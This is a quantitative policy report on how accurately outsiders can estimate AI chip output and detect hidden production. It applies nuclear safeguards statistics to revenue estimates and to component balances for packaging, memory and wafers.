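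Inspectors can estimate some systematic errors by measuring a standard whose plutonium content they know. Burr, Bonner and colleagues explain in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards* that statisticians usually estimate the random and systematic errors of each measurement method separately. Chip analysts have few standards to measure against. One is Jensen Huang's statement that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips. It can reveal an error in the Hopper estimate, but not whether the same error affects estimates for other chips.

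### Intervals that are too narrow

The width rule works only if 90% intervals contain the true value nine times in ten. Nuclear inspectors make a similar assumption. According to the IAEA, they traditionally treat their estimate of σ as its true value. But they can base that estimate on paired operator and inspector measurements from a large number of inspections. Chip analysts rarely learn a maker's true output, so they can rarely check whether their intervals are too narrow.

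Suppose an analyst's 90% intervals contain the truth only 70% of the time, with equal numbers of misses above and below. The false-alarm rate then rises from 5% to 15%, and a maker whose hidden production equals the full width of the interval also escapes detection 15% of the time. To restore the intended rates, the analyst would have to make the interval about 1.6 times as wide. For estimates uncertain by a factor k, this raises k from 1.5 to about 1.9. A maker would then have to hide about 90% as many chips as it declared, instead of 50%, before the analyst could reliably notice.

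An interval can also contain the true value nine times in ten and still mislead if the remaining errors are very large. Statisticians call such a distribution of errors fat-tailed. Errors in estimates of chip output might be fat-tailed because an analyst who misunderstands a contract or misses a large customer can be wrong by far more than usual.

The rule for 5% false alarms and 95% detection depends only on where the ends of the interval lie, so fat tails don't affect it. They matter when someone uses the bell curve to set a stricter alarm. Suppose the errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of fat tails, and the 90% interval is correct. An outsider who used the bell curve to aim for 1% false alarms would get about 2.2%, and would have to set the alarm level more than a third higher to reach 1%.

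Analysts who treat their largest errors as special cases can fail to notice that their error distribution has fat tails. The IAEA warns that discarding unusual measurements without a clear explanation can make the remaining ones look more consistent than they are.

### Estimates built on the declarer's figures

The test also assumes that hiding chips leaves the outsider's estimate unchanged. That holds when the estimate comes from data the maker doesn't control. If the maker supplies some of the data, it can change the estimate and its declared figure together.

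Nuclear inspectors have names for two versions of this problem. In "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for), someone removes plutonium and honestly records that it is no longer there. The loss appears in the sum, and the diverter hopes that it will pass for measurement error. In "diversion into D", the diverter leaves the missing plutonium in the records, so the sum balances and only an inspector who measures the containers can discover the loss. Operators may also be able to adjust the sum itself, for example by exaggerating how much plutonium they threw away as waste. A chipmaker who records working chips as scrap does much the same thing.

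For chips, the detection threshold depends on how much the concealment lowers the outsider's estimate. If hiding 100,000 chips also lowers the estimate by 50,000, the residual rises by only 50,000. The threshold then doubles, from 329,000 chips to 658,000 in the invented case, although the error bar looks the same. If the outsider relies entirely on the maker's accounts, and the maker leaves out the revenue from its hidden chips, the estimate falls by as much as the declaration. The residual then contains only the usual error, and hiding more chips doesn't make an alarm any more likely.

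## How accurate are public estimates of AI chip output?

Outside analysts can measure the typical error in their estimates only when someone discloses actual output, and chipmakers rarely do. Nvidia and Amazon have both published totals that can be compared with outside estimates. For most other chipmakers, the best evidence of accuracy is how much analysts disagree with one another and how much they later revise their own figures.

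### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's sales of Blackwell chips, which brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025, are a simple example of the revenue method. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earned between $33,000 and $42,000 per chip, so it sold between 262,000 and 333,000 chips, or about 297,000 at a mid-range price of $37,000. Two-thirds of that quarter fell in 2024, so Epoch AI's table shows 201,000 Blackwell chips for the last three months of that year.

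Estimates for most quarters involve more guesswork, because Nvidia reports a single revenue figure for all its AI computing products, which was $102.3 billion for the year to January 2025. Epoch AI counts 95–99% of this as hardware revenue and divides it among chip types, partly using executives' remarks to investors, such as a statement that Blackwell made up "nearly 70%" of the total in the quarter to April 2025. Prices are harder to estimate, because customers pay different amounts and Nvidia earns more per chip when it sells chips inside complete servers. Published figures for a single H100 in 2024 ranged from $20,000 to $40,000.

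Epoch AI turns these doubts into an interval by repeating the calculation many times. Each time, it draws the price, the revenue share and the other inputs at random from their own ranges and calculates the number of chips. The median result is the best guess, and the range of the central 90% of results is the 90% interval.

The uncertainty interval reflects only the doubts that the analyst included. Its width also depends on whether the model samples related inputs together or independently. For example, much of the evidence for the price of Nvidia's B300 is about the older B200, so if one price estimate is too high, the other probably is too. A model that sampled the two prices independently would let their errors cancel, and its interval for the total would be too narrow.

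In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of an estimate's interval is typically about twice the bottom, but this ratio varies a lot from chip to chip. In the late January 2026 edition, it is usually about 1.4 for Nvidia's main chips. It is 1.6 for Google's TPU v6e in mid-2025, 3.3 for the TPU v7 in its first quarter, and 4.4 for AMD's MI325X in the third quarter of 2025.

The wider intervals reflect poorer evidence. AMD reports its AI chips and server processors as one business and only occasionally says how much the AI chips earned. Neither Google nor Broadcom publishes the price Google pays for TPUs, so Epoch AI estimates it by adding Broadcom's estimated profit to the estimated cost of making the chip. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,000 if Broadcom keeps 50% of the price and nearly $2,900 if it keeps 65%, and both margins are within Epoch AI's range.

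### Nvidia's totals

In October 2025, Jensen Huang presented a slide that showed a total of 6 million Blackwell GPUs. According to the small print, Nvidia was counting each die as a GPU, and each Blackwell package contains two dies, so the total represented 3 million chips. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) and CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) both repeated the 6 million figure without comment. An outsider who missed the small print would have overestimated the number of chips by 3 million.

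Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips against Nvidia's 4 million, about 8% too many, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, 15% too few.

The Hopper result isn't a real test, because Epoch AI knew Huang's figure and raised its price assumptions partly to fit it. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a bug that had made its code use higher prices than intended for 2024 and 2025. Fixing the bug pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed.

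Epoch AI didn't adjust its estimate of Hopper revenue, which matches Huang's figures less closely. The estimate totals about $126 billion, while Huang put the revenue at $100 billion. Rounding may explain some of the gap. But Huang's revenue and chip count imply an average price of $25,000, and at that price $126 billion would have meant 5 million chips, about 25% more than his count.

Epoch AI also knew the Blackwell total before it published, but it left the disagreement in place, so the comparison is still informative. The upper ends of the 90% intervals for its quarterly Blackwell estimates add up to 2.97 million, still just short of Nvidia's figure. This one miss is a reason to doubt the intervals, though it can't prove that they are too narrow. Epoch AI's estimates imply an average price of about $39,000 per Blackwell chip, and an average of $33,000 would close the gap by giving 3 million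 chips. That lower price is within the $30,000–35,000 per chip that HSBC analysts had estimated for the GB200, a module with two Blackwell chips.

An underestimate like this would help a cheat. If Nvidia had declared 2.54 million Blackwell chips instead of 3 million, its declaration would have matched the public estimate. The 460,000 chips left out have the computing power of about 1.2 million H100s, eight times what a cheat would need to repeat Grok 4's training run in 100 days.

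Epoch AI's errors for Hopper and Blackwell partly cancel when the chips are counted together. Its total for both is 6.84 million chips, 2% below Nvidia's 7 million. Epoch AI suspects that it may have credited some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. Because a Blackwell chip is rated at about 2.5 times the speed of an H100, the combined estimate is further off in computing power, at about 7% too low in H100e. The 7% error is the relevant one for an agreement that limits computing power.

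### Amazon's total

Amazon provided a cleaner test because Epoch AI published its estimate before Amazon announced a figure. The first edition of the dataset came out on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). That edition put output of Trainium2, Amazon's main AI chip, at 2.5 million through the end of 2025. In late January, Epoch AI still noted in its table that it was "relatively confident" the total exceeded 2 million. On 5 February, Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed".

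The estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure. That figure is somewhat uncertain because "landed" could mean delivered or already running, and the count may describe early February instead of the end of December. Epoch AI suggests allowing about 10% for this uncertainty. Even if the true total was 1.54 million, the estimate would still be more than 60% too high.

Amazon doesn't publish enough about its Trainium2 revenue for the revenue method to work, so Epoch AI had started with its data centres. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggested that two large data centres built for Anthropic held about a million of the chips at the end of 2025. That figure may well have been right, but the number of chips Amazon had elsewhere was harder to estimate.

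In a later version of the calculation, Epoch AI assumed that the two sites held 70–85% of the Trainium2 chips Anthropic used, and that Anthropic used 60–90% of all Trainium2 chips. This gave an estimated total of 1.9 million chips, with a 90% interval from 1.3 million to 2.7 million. If Amazon's total is correct and the two sites held about a million chips, they had nearly three-quarters of all Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI's assumptions allow a share of at most 77%.

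Under an agreement, this error would have led an outsider to wrongly suspect Amazon of hiding 1.1 million chips, or about 740,000 H100e, because the January figure was well above the alarm level for a typical interval, which is 1.41 times the declaration.

Other public evidence was closer. In February 2025, the bank Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Adding the 300,000 or so that Epoch AI now assigns to 2024 gives about 1.4 million. But an outsider in January 2026 had no obvious reason to prefer this forecast, which was made almost a year before anyone could check it. For the older chips that Amazon produced in 2024, the analysts' figures still imply anything from 200,000 to a million.

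Epoch AI knew which of its estimates were weak. Before Amazon's announcement, it was least confident in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips. It is most confident in its figures for Nvidia.

### A company that publishes its own count

An outsider who knows a chip designer's revenue exactly can still miscount its chips if the average price has changed. Cambricon, the Chinese designer that reports its unit totals, sold 117,436 units in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about 110,000 of them were its main AI chip, the Siyuan 590. Dividing the revenue by that estimate gives an average price of 58,760 yuan, 26% more than in 2024. An outsider who applied the exact 2024 price to 2025 revenue would therefore have counted about 139,000 chips, 26% too many.

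According to Epoch AI, ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was almost the only large buyer in 2024 and could demand a discount. By 2025, Cambricon had several large customers, and the United States had banned exports of Nvidia's competing H20. Outsiders could have read about both developments, but would have found it hard to guess that together they accounted for a 26% change.

Sales are also a poor substitute for production. Cambricon made 127,673 units in 2025, about 10,000 more than it sold, so even a perfect estimate of its sales would have understated its output by 8%.

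The market research firm IDC put Cambricon's 2025 total at 116,000 accelerator cards, about 1% below the company's own figure, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. But IDC may have known the company's figure when it made its estimate. Cambricon's figure also probably includes several thousand small chips for other devices, while IDC's covers accelerator cards.

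### Analysts against one another

When no company reveals the truth, two analysts' estimates of the same thing show at least how wrong one of them must be. Epoch AI estimates how many 3-nanometre wafers TSMC ships by dividing TSMC's revenue from that process by an assumed price of $20,000 per wafer. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, has its own figures:

| Quarter of 2025 | Epoch AI (thousand wafers) | SemiAnalysis (thousand wafers) | Epoch AI higher by |
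|---|---|---|---|
| First | 244 | 215 | 13% |
| Second | 302 | 285 | 6% |
| Third | 332 | 300 | 11% |
| Fourth | 400 | 385 | 4% |

SemiAnalysis's quarterly figure is never higher than Epoch AI's, and Epoch AI's total for 2025 is 8% above SemiAnalysis's. Random differences would sometimes have gone the other way and partly cancelled over the year. The gap probably persists because Epoch AI uses the same assumed wafer price in every quarter. If TSMC actually earned about $21,600 per wafer, which is within Epoch AI's price range, the gap for the year disappears.

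Estimates of CoWoS packaging agree closely for some customers but not for others. For Nvidia in 2024, Epoch AI estimates 187,000 wafers and the bank JP Morgan estimates 192,000. For AMD, their estimates are 49,000 and 45,000. For Google's chips, Epoch AI estimates 51,000, while JP Morgan estimates 70,000, or 37% more.

JP Morgan's figure is for Broadcom, which also designs chips for Meta, so it may include more than Google's chips. Meta's chips seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. Meta reported paying Broadcom about $1 billion in 2024, while Epoch AI estimates that Google paid $7–7.5 billion. If Meta's chips needed packaging in proportion to that spending, they used about 7,000 wafers, just over a third of the gap. JP Morgan doesn't publish its method, so outsiders can't determine what explains the rest.

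Agreement between analysts can be weak evidence of accuracy when their estimates share a source. Epoch AI notes that its estimate of Google's share of CoWoS demand in 2025, 13%, matches one from the industry website SemiWiki. But Epoch AI also relies on SemiWiki for TSMC's total CoWoS capacity. If that total is wrong, both shares could be wrong in the same way.

### Huawei

Huawei publishes neither its output of Ascend AI chips nor its revenue from them, and outside estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four.

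| Source | Ascend chips in 2025 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | Possibly only chips made entirely within China |
| Bloomberg | 300,000 | The 910C model only |
| Bernstein, an investment research firm | 700,000 | 350,000 of the older 910B and 350,000 of the 910C |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | 152,000 of the 910B and 653,000 of the 910C |
| IDC | 812,000 | Shipments in China |

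Much of this spread arises because the estimates count different things. Epoch AI suspects that the Commerce Department left out chips that used imported parts. Huawei relied until recently on processor dies made by TSMC and on imported memory, so that omission would exclude a large part of its output. Without the Commerce Department's figure and Bloomberg's, which covers one chip model, the highest estimate is only 16% above the lowest.

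Bernstein and SemiAnalysis differ more on computing power than on the number of chips, because they assume different mixes of 910Bs and 910Cs, and a 910C has about 2.3 times the computing power of a 910B. At Epoch AI's conversion rates, Bernstein's mix comes to about 386,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) and SemiAnalysis's to about 552,000, or 43% more. Epoch AI favored SemiAnalysis's 910C figure because SemiAnalysis's work was more detailed. Epoch AI's own estimate is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Bernstein's mix falls well below that interval. Epoch AI calls its ranges for Huawei's unit counts "relatively unprincipled" and advises readers not to take them too literally. Yet these ranges are about as narrow as its ranges for Nvidia's main chips, which rest on much better evidence.

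Bernstein and SemiAnalysis both estimated that Huawei made 450,000 of its 910B chips in 2024, and the Chinese outlet 36Kr reported about 400,000, but the *Financial Times* put the number at only 200,000.

Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double its output of the 910C in 2026, to about 600,000 chips. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.123 million high-end AI chips for cloud computing that year. More than half would come from Huawei, which implies at least 1.06 million Huawei chips. Both figures could turn out to be right, because Bloomberg's is a plan for one model and DIGITIMES's forecast covers several.

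DIGITIMES also expects total Chinese shipments to grow by 136%, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. IDC counts 1.65 million that year, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. IDC's wider category, which covers AI accelerator cards in general, may explain the difference. IDC's count is also higher for foreign chips. It has about 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped to China in 2025, whereas Epoch AI's table has only about 530,000 H20s, the one model it lists for China that year. The difference could be weaker cards that Epoch AI doesn't track, smuggled chips or error.

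Huawei's own statements reveal little about how many AI chips it makes. At its annual conference in September 2026, it announced that customers had deployed over 1,000 "super-nodes", large systems that link many 910C chips, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). An outsider who knew how many chips each super-node contained could calculate a minimum for 910C output, but not a total, because Huawei also sells the chips in smaller systems. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, has also claimed that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but he gave no sales figures, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*.

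### Revisions and omissions

Estimates of how many chips were made in 2024 and 2025 still change. If a newer estimate is closer to the truth, the size of the revision shows roughly how wrong the older one was.

On 29 January 2026, within three weeks of the first edition of its estimates, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36%, largely because experts had persuaded it that Google switches to new TPU models faster than it had assumed. The estimated number of chips rose by only 5%. Google has not published a total to check either version against.

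Epoch AI has published different figures for the share of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity that went to the four US designers in 2025. One Epoch AI analysis gives over 90%, while its full account of its methods gives about 87%. For leading-edge logic wafers, the shares are about 12% and 10%, respectively. The calculations use different assumptions about timing and unfinished stock. One dates a chip's logic wafer to 16 weeks before the chip's sale, and the other to 10 weeks before. One assumes that 50% of Nvidia's unfinished chips have already used packaging capacity, and the other assumes 70%.

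Even a small change, from 90% to 87%, raises the capacity left for everyone else from under 10% to 13% of the total, and diverted chips would show up in that remainder.

Bookkeeping mistakes can be just as large. Epoch AI's companion dataset on who owns AI chips counted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, which inflated the world total by about a million H100e, or 5%, until Epoch corrected it in April 2026.

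Revisions show only the errors that someone has noticed. Two changes can also hide each other by offsetting, as Epoch AI's bug fix and higher prices did in the Hopper total.

Some errors come from leaving out chip designers. Epoch AI doesn't count chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Intel or several start-ups, and thinks the omitted designers together probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. At the end of 2025, that could have been as much as 2 million H100e. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, though most of them are probably much weaker than an H100.

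### Thresholds from observed errors

These errors can serve as σ in the detection rule. If an estimate was wrong by a factor f, and that error was typical (one standard deviation), the threshold is f to the power of 3.29 for a 5% false-alarm rate and a 95% detection probability. For Blackwell, f is 3 ÷ 2.54, or 1.18, which gives a threshold of 1.73. A maker would therefore have to hide about 73 chips for every 100 it declared before an outsider could reliably notice, compared with 37 under Epoch AI's published interval.

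A single error is weak evidence of a method's typical error, because a method that is usually wrong by 30% will sometimes come within 5% by luck. The gap between two analysts' estimates is even weaker evidence, since both may have made the same mistake. Only the Blackwell and Trainium2 rows below compare an estimated chip count with a company's own total that Epoch AI hadn't used to adjust the estimate. Each threshold is the number of hidden units (chips, wafers or H100e, depending on the row) per 100 declared that would give a 95% chance of detection.

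| Method and case | Observed error or disagreement | Threshold from published interval | Threshold from observed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ÷ price: Nvidia Blackwell chips, to October 2025 | 15% below Nvidia's total | 37 | 73 |
| Revenue split between models: Nvidia Hopper, to October 2025 | Revenue 26% above Nvidia's figure | 40 | 114 |
| Scaling up from data centres: Amazon Trainium2 chips, to end of 2025 | 79% above Amazon's total | No interval in January 2026 | 570 |
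| Wafer revenue ÷ wafer price: TSMC 3-nanometre wafers, 2025 | Epoch AI 8% above SemiAnalysis | 29 | 28 |
| Packaging estimates: CoWoS wafers for Google, 2024 | JP Morgan 37% above Epoch AI | None given | 180 |
| Analysts' counts: Huawei Ascend in H100e, 2025 | SemiAnalysis 43% above Bernstein | 38 | 220 |
| Revised mix of models: Google TPUs in H100e | New estimate 36% above old | About 60 (TPU v6e, mid-2025) | 175 |

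## How large a diversion from a declared line would show?

Chips with no recorded sale add nothing to reported revenue, so dividing revenue by price can't reveal them. Honest companies have unsold chips too. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report cited in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip components data. Earlier that year, a US export ban left Nvidia with 600,000–700,000 H20s it couldn't sell, and it wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory, which outsiders could see in its accounts. A company hiding chips would leave them out of its inventory figures as well as its sales figures.

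Hidden chips still need silicon, packaging and memory, though, and other companies supply all three. An outsider can therefore add up what the suppliers produced and subtract what the declared chips should have used:

residual = component supply − components needed for the declared chips

In this calculation, the outsider accepts the declared number of chips and checks whether the suppliers produced much more than those chips required. This doesn't depend on the price of a finished chip, which caused much of the error in the revenue estimates. Instead, the outsider needs to know how much of each component goes into a chip and how much of it the factories waste.

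### From chips to components

Epoch AI converts chips into components with three formulas:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer if every die worked × die yield × packaging yield)

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

memory spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Die yield is the share of processor dies that pass their tests, and packaging yield is the share of packages that survive assembly. Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because a failed package usually ruins the dies and memory inside it.

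Epoch AI's cost estimates imply roughly how many chips each wafer supplies for Nvidia's B300, its best-selling AI chip at the end of 2025. The older B200 costs about $6,400 to make, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data. The B300 has 96 gigabytes more memory, which at $15 a gigabyte brings the cost to about $7,840. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025, packaging made up 15% and logic 13% of the four US designers' spending on components. If the B300 is typical, its packaging costs about $1,180 and its logic about $1,020. The type of CoWoS that the B300 uses costs about $17,000 per wafer, and its logic wafers cost about $17,500. One CoWoS wafer therefore produces about 14.5 finished chips, and one logic wafer supplies about 17.

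These numbers are rough. Epoch AI estimates that packaging makes up 11–19% of the cost, which is consistent with anywhere from 11 to 20 chips per CoWoS wafer.

Suppose the invented chipmaker's one million declared chips are B300s. They would need about 69,000 CoWoS wafers, 58,000 logic wafers and $4.3 billion of memory. If the chipmaker secretly made 200,000 more, it would need another 14,000 CoWoS wafers, 12,000 logic wafers and nearly $900 million of memory. The extra amounts are about 2% of the world's 2025 supply of CoWoS, 0.3% of its leading-edge logic wafers and 2.5% of its HBM. To detect the extra chips, an outsider would have to know the total supply, and everyone else's use of it, more accurately than that.

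### Packaging

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity. The industry reports that Epoch AI relies on put it at 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. If capacity grew steadily during 2025, it averaged 50,000–57,500 wafers a month, or 600,000–690,000 for the year. The reports don't state how likely the true figures are to fall within their ranges. If the annual range is a 90% interval, the detection threshold equals its width, 90,000 wafers, at the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 95% detection probability, before allowing for any other error.

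A maker could package 1.3 million B300s on 90,000 wafers. Each B300 is rated at about 2.5 H100e, so together they would equal about 3.3 million H100e, or 25% of the 13 million H100e sold in 2025. Repeating Grok 4's training run in 100 days would take 145,000 H100e, or 58,000 B300s. Those would need 4,000 wafers, which TSMC could process in less than two days at its late-2025 rate.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI gives a narrower range of about 580,000–625,000 wafers, for a 12-month period that starts eight weeks earlier to allow for the delay between packaging and sale. This range is 45,000 wafers wide, which would lower the threshold to 1.6 million H100e, still eleven times the amount needed for the Grok 4 run.

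The outsider also has to estimate how many wafers the declared chips used. Epoch AI puts the four US designers' use in 2025 at about 87% of capacity, or 561,000 wafers. An honest declaration would remove the error that comes from guessing how many chips they made, but the outsider would still be unsure how many packages fit on a wafer and how many failed.

The gap between analysts gives some idea of the remaining error. For 2024, JP Morgan's figures for Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom add up to 307,000 wafers, 7% more than Epoch AI's 287,000 for Nvidia, AMD and Google. Part of the gap probably comes from different chip counts and from Broadcom's other customers, but the analysts may also share some mistakes, which the gap would not show. An allowance of 10% either way seems reasonable, though it is a guess.

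Ten per cent of 561,000 wafers is about 56,000, so the interval for use is 112,000 wafers wide. If the errors in supply and use are independent, they will sometimes cancel, and the two widths combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(90,000² + 112,000²) ≈ 144,000 wafers

The threshold is then about 2.1 million B300s, or 5.2 million H100e, which is 40% of the computing power sold in 2025. Packaging those chips would take 144,000 wafers, or 22% of CoWoS capacity. The share of computing power is higher because the hidden chips in this example are all B300s, while the industry's real output included many weaker chips, and because some chips packaged in 2025 were still unsold at the end of the year.

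Epoch AI's own simulation implies a smaller error. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives approximately a 0% chance that the four designers' true use of CoWoS in 2025 exceeded the supply. If that means less than 0.5%, the residual's standard deviation is below about 33,000 wafers, and the threshold is below 107,000 wafers. But the related analysis with the narrower supply range draws each uncertain quantity independently, so its interval is too narrow if, for example, the estimates of packages per wafer for two Nvidia chips are wrong in the same direction. The larger threshold seems safer, and even the smaller one corresponds to 3.9 million H100e.

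Timing adds a little more uncertainty. Epoch AI puts the delay between packaging and sale at six to ten weeks. TSMC's capacity was growing so fast in 2025 that moving the 12-month period by two weeks changes the total by about 15,000 wafers. That would barely affect the threshold of 144,000 wafers, but it is nearly four times the number needed for the Grok 4 run.

The same calculation gives a higher threshold for 2026. In industry forecasts, TSMC reaches 90,000–110,000 wafers a month by the end of the year, which implies 930,000–1,110,000 for the whole year. The uncertainty in supply alone is 180,000 wafers, twice as much as in 2025. Demand has been growing too. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. As the industry grows, the same percentage error amounts to more chips.

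### Memory

Analysts measure HBM supply in dollars. Micron told investors that the world market was about $35 billion in 2025, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the four US designers used $31.5 billion of it, including memory they had bought but not yet put into chips. That leaves $3.5 billion of Micron's figure.

Epoch AI also gives about a 5% chance that the four designers' true use exceeded the total supply. If the errors follow a bell curve, the residual of $3.5 billion is therefore 1.645 standard deviations above zero:

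σ = $3.5 billion ÷ 1.645 ≈ $2.1 billion

detection threshold = 3.29 × $2.1 billion ≈ $7 billion

The threshold is a fifth of the whole market. It is twice the residual because 3.29 is twice 1.645. It is somewhat sensitive to the 5% chance, which is approximate. A 3% chance would give a threshold of about $6.1 billion, and a 7% chance would give about $7.8 billion.

At $15 a gigabyte, the HBM in a B300 costs $4,320, so $7 billion would buy enough for about 1.6 million B300s. That is 4.1 million H100e, or 31% of 2025 output. This estimate ignores the few per cent of memory lost in failed packages. The HBM for a training run the size of Grok 4's would cost only about $250 million, or 0.7% of the HBM market.

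A cheat could hide more computing power by choosing a chip with less memory. Like the B300, the B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, but it has 192 gigabytes of memory instead of 288. The same $7 billion would supply about 2.4 million B200s, or 6.1 million H100e. Having less memory per chip might reduce performance, but many of the largest models to date were trained on chips with even less.

An outsider who knew exactly how many chips each company declared could work out how many gigabytes of HBM they contain, but would still need the average price per gigabyte to compare that amount with a market measured in dollars. Epoch AI says HBM generally costs $10–20 a gigabyte. Even if the outsider knew the year's average price to within 10%, the spending of $31.5 billion would be uncertain by about $3.2 billion either way, which alone gives a threshold of $6.3 billion.

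Analysts also disagree about how much memory is left over. TrendForce estimates that the four designers had a combined 95% of the market in 2025, which leaves $1.75 billion, whereas Epoch AI estimates 90%, which leaves $3.5 billion. The difference could supply memory for about 400,000 B300s, or a million H100e.

Late 2025 looks more promising, because HBM was so scarce that a secret buyer would have had trouble finding any. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 97% of the supply in the fourth quarter. The remaining 3% was worth about $340 million, enough for about 195,000 H100e. If outsiders could trust these estimates, they could almost rule out hidden production on the scale of the Grok 4 run, at least for that quarter.

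But the 97% depends heavily on guesses about Nvidia's inventory. In January 2026 Nvidia had $3.8 billion of raw materials, of which Epoch AI attributes about three-quarters to AI chips. It assumes that HBM made up half of the AI chip materials, with a range of 30–70%, and that Nvidia bought 70% of that HBM in the last quarter of 2025. Raising the HBM share from 30% to 70% adds about $800 million to Nvidia's estimated purchases for the quarter, more than twice the residual.

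### Logic wafers

The logic balance starts with an estimate of the number of wafers sold, which is TSMC's reported wafer revenue divided by an assumed price. The market is so large that a small percentage error in that price amounts to many AI chips.

TSMC earned about $25.6 billion from 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 and $38 billion from 5-nanometre ones. Epoch AI uses estimated wafer prices to convert this revenue into about 3.4 million wafers. It assumes that TSMC has 90% of the world's capacity, which gives a world total of about 3.8 million. The four AI chip designers used about 10% of those wafers, or 380,000.

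Each step adds uncertainty. Epoch AI puts the price of a 3-nanometre wafer at $17,000–22,000, the price of a 5-nanometre wafer at $16,000–19,000, and TSMC's share at 85–95%. If these errors are independent, the interval for world supply is about 700,000 wafers wide. If the two price estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction, it is closer to 900,000. Even the narrower interval gives a threshold nearly twice the total number of wafers the four designers used.

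At 17 chips per wafer, 700,000 wafers could supply 12 million B300s, or about 30 million H100e, more than twice the world's sales in 2025. Nobody could have packaged that many chips, so the logic balance can't detect any physically possible diversion. A separate Epoch AI analysis gives a narrower range for supply, 3.2–3.5 million wafers. Even if that were a 90% interval, the threshold would be 300,000 wafers, enough for about as much computing power as the industry sold in 2025.

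The calculation also leaves out the harder task of subtracting the wafers that went into phones and other products, which outsiders would have to do to find hidden AI dies. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably uses more 3-nanometre wafers than all four AI designers combined. A 5% error in the estimate of wafers used by everyone other than those four designers would be about 170,000 wafers, enough for 7 million H100e.

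| Component and source of error | Detection threshold | As B300 chips | As H100e | Share of 2025 sales | Multiple of the Grok 4 run's 145,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS, supply only | 90,000 wafers | 1.3 million | 3.3 million | 25% | 22 |
| CoWoS, supply and use | 144,000 wafers | 2.1 million | 5.2 million | 40% | 36 |
| HBM, supply and use | $7 billion | 1.6 million | 4.1 million | 31% | 28 |
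| Logic, supply only | 700,000 wafers | 12 million | 30 million | 230% | 207 |

All the thresholds in the table are well above any plausible goal quantity. The lowest is more than three times the loosest goal considered earlier, a million H100e to preserve the balance between two large rivals. The 290 H100e that could reach the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed limit in 100 days would need only eight CoWoS wafers.

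The table also covers only a supply chain with unusually good public data. Epoch AI doesn't track the components that go into Huawei's or Cambricon's chips, so it offers no similar balance for them.

### Why some supply is always unexplained

The thresholds measure how far the residual would have to rise above its normal level, which isn't zero. Epoch AI estimates that about 13% of CoWoS capacity in 2025, or 84,000 wafers, didn't go to any of the four designers. A cheat could package about 3 million H100e on that many wafers, enough for 21 Grok 4 runs. An outsider who assumed that every unexplained wafer held hidden chips would have alleged that much undeclared production.

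Some of these wafers went to designers that Epoch AI doesn't track, such as Meta and Microsoft. JP Morgan estimates 96,000 wafers for Broadcom in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 81,000 for Google's TPUs alone. If the entire 15,000-wafer difference went to other customers' chips, it would account for about a sixth of the residual.

A second cause is unused capacity at TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the next, then only 83–86% for the rest of 2025. Their share fell because TSMC was adding capacity quickly. Industry reports also described unsold stock of the older type of CoWoS in mid-2025, while the type that Blackwell chips need remained scarce. Idle lines therefore look like a good explanation, but a diversion that began in April 2025 could have produced the same percentages. The older type would still have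 been useful to a cheat, since Nvidia's H100 and H200 use it.

Idle capacity creates a more serious problem for the CoWoS balance, because the supply figure measures what TSMC's lines could process, whether or not they run. Suppose a company declares all the chips it makes and 84,000 wafers' worth of capacity stands idle, leaving a residual of 84,000 wafers. If the company then secretly uses the idle lines to make 3 million H100e, the residual stays the same. The hidden chips would raise it only if they took the place of declared ones, or if TSMC built more capacity to make them.

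To notice the change, outsiders would need to know how much capacity was really idle and how much other designers used. If they could estimate this innocent part of the residual only to within 50%, or 42,000 wafers either way, the CoWoS threshold would rise from 144,000 wafers to about 167,000, or 6 million H100e. The HBM balance has less of this weakness because its supply figure measures sales. That figure includes memory the three manufacturers sell for hidden chips, unless they hide the sales too.

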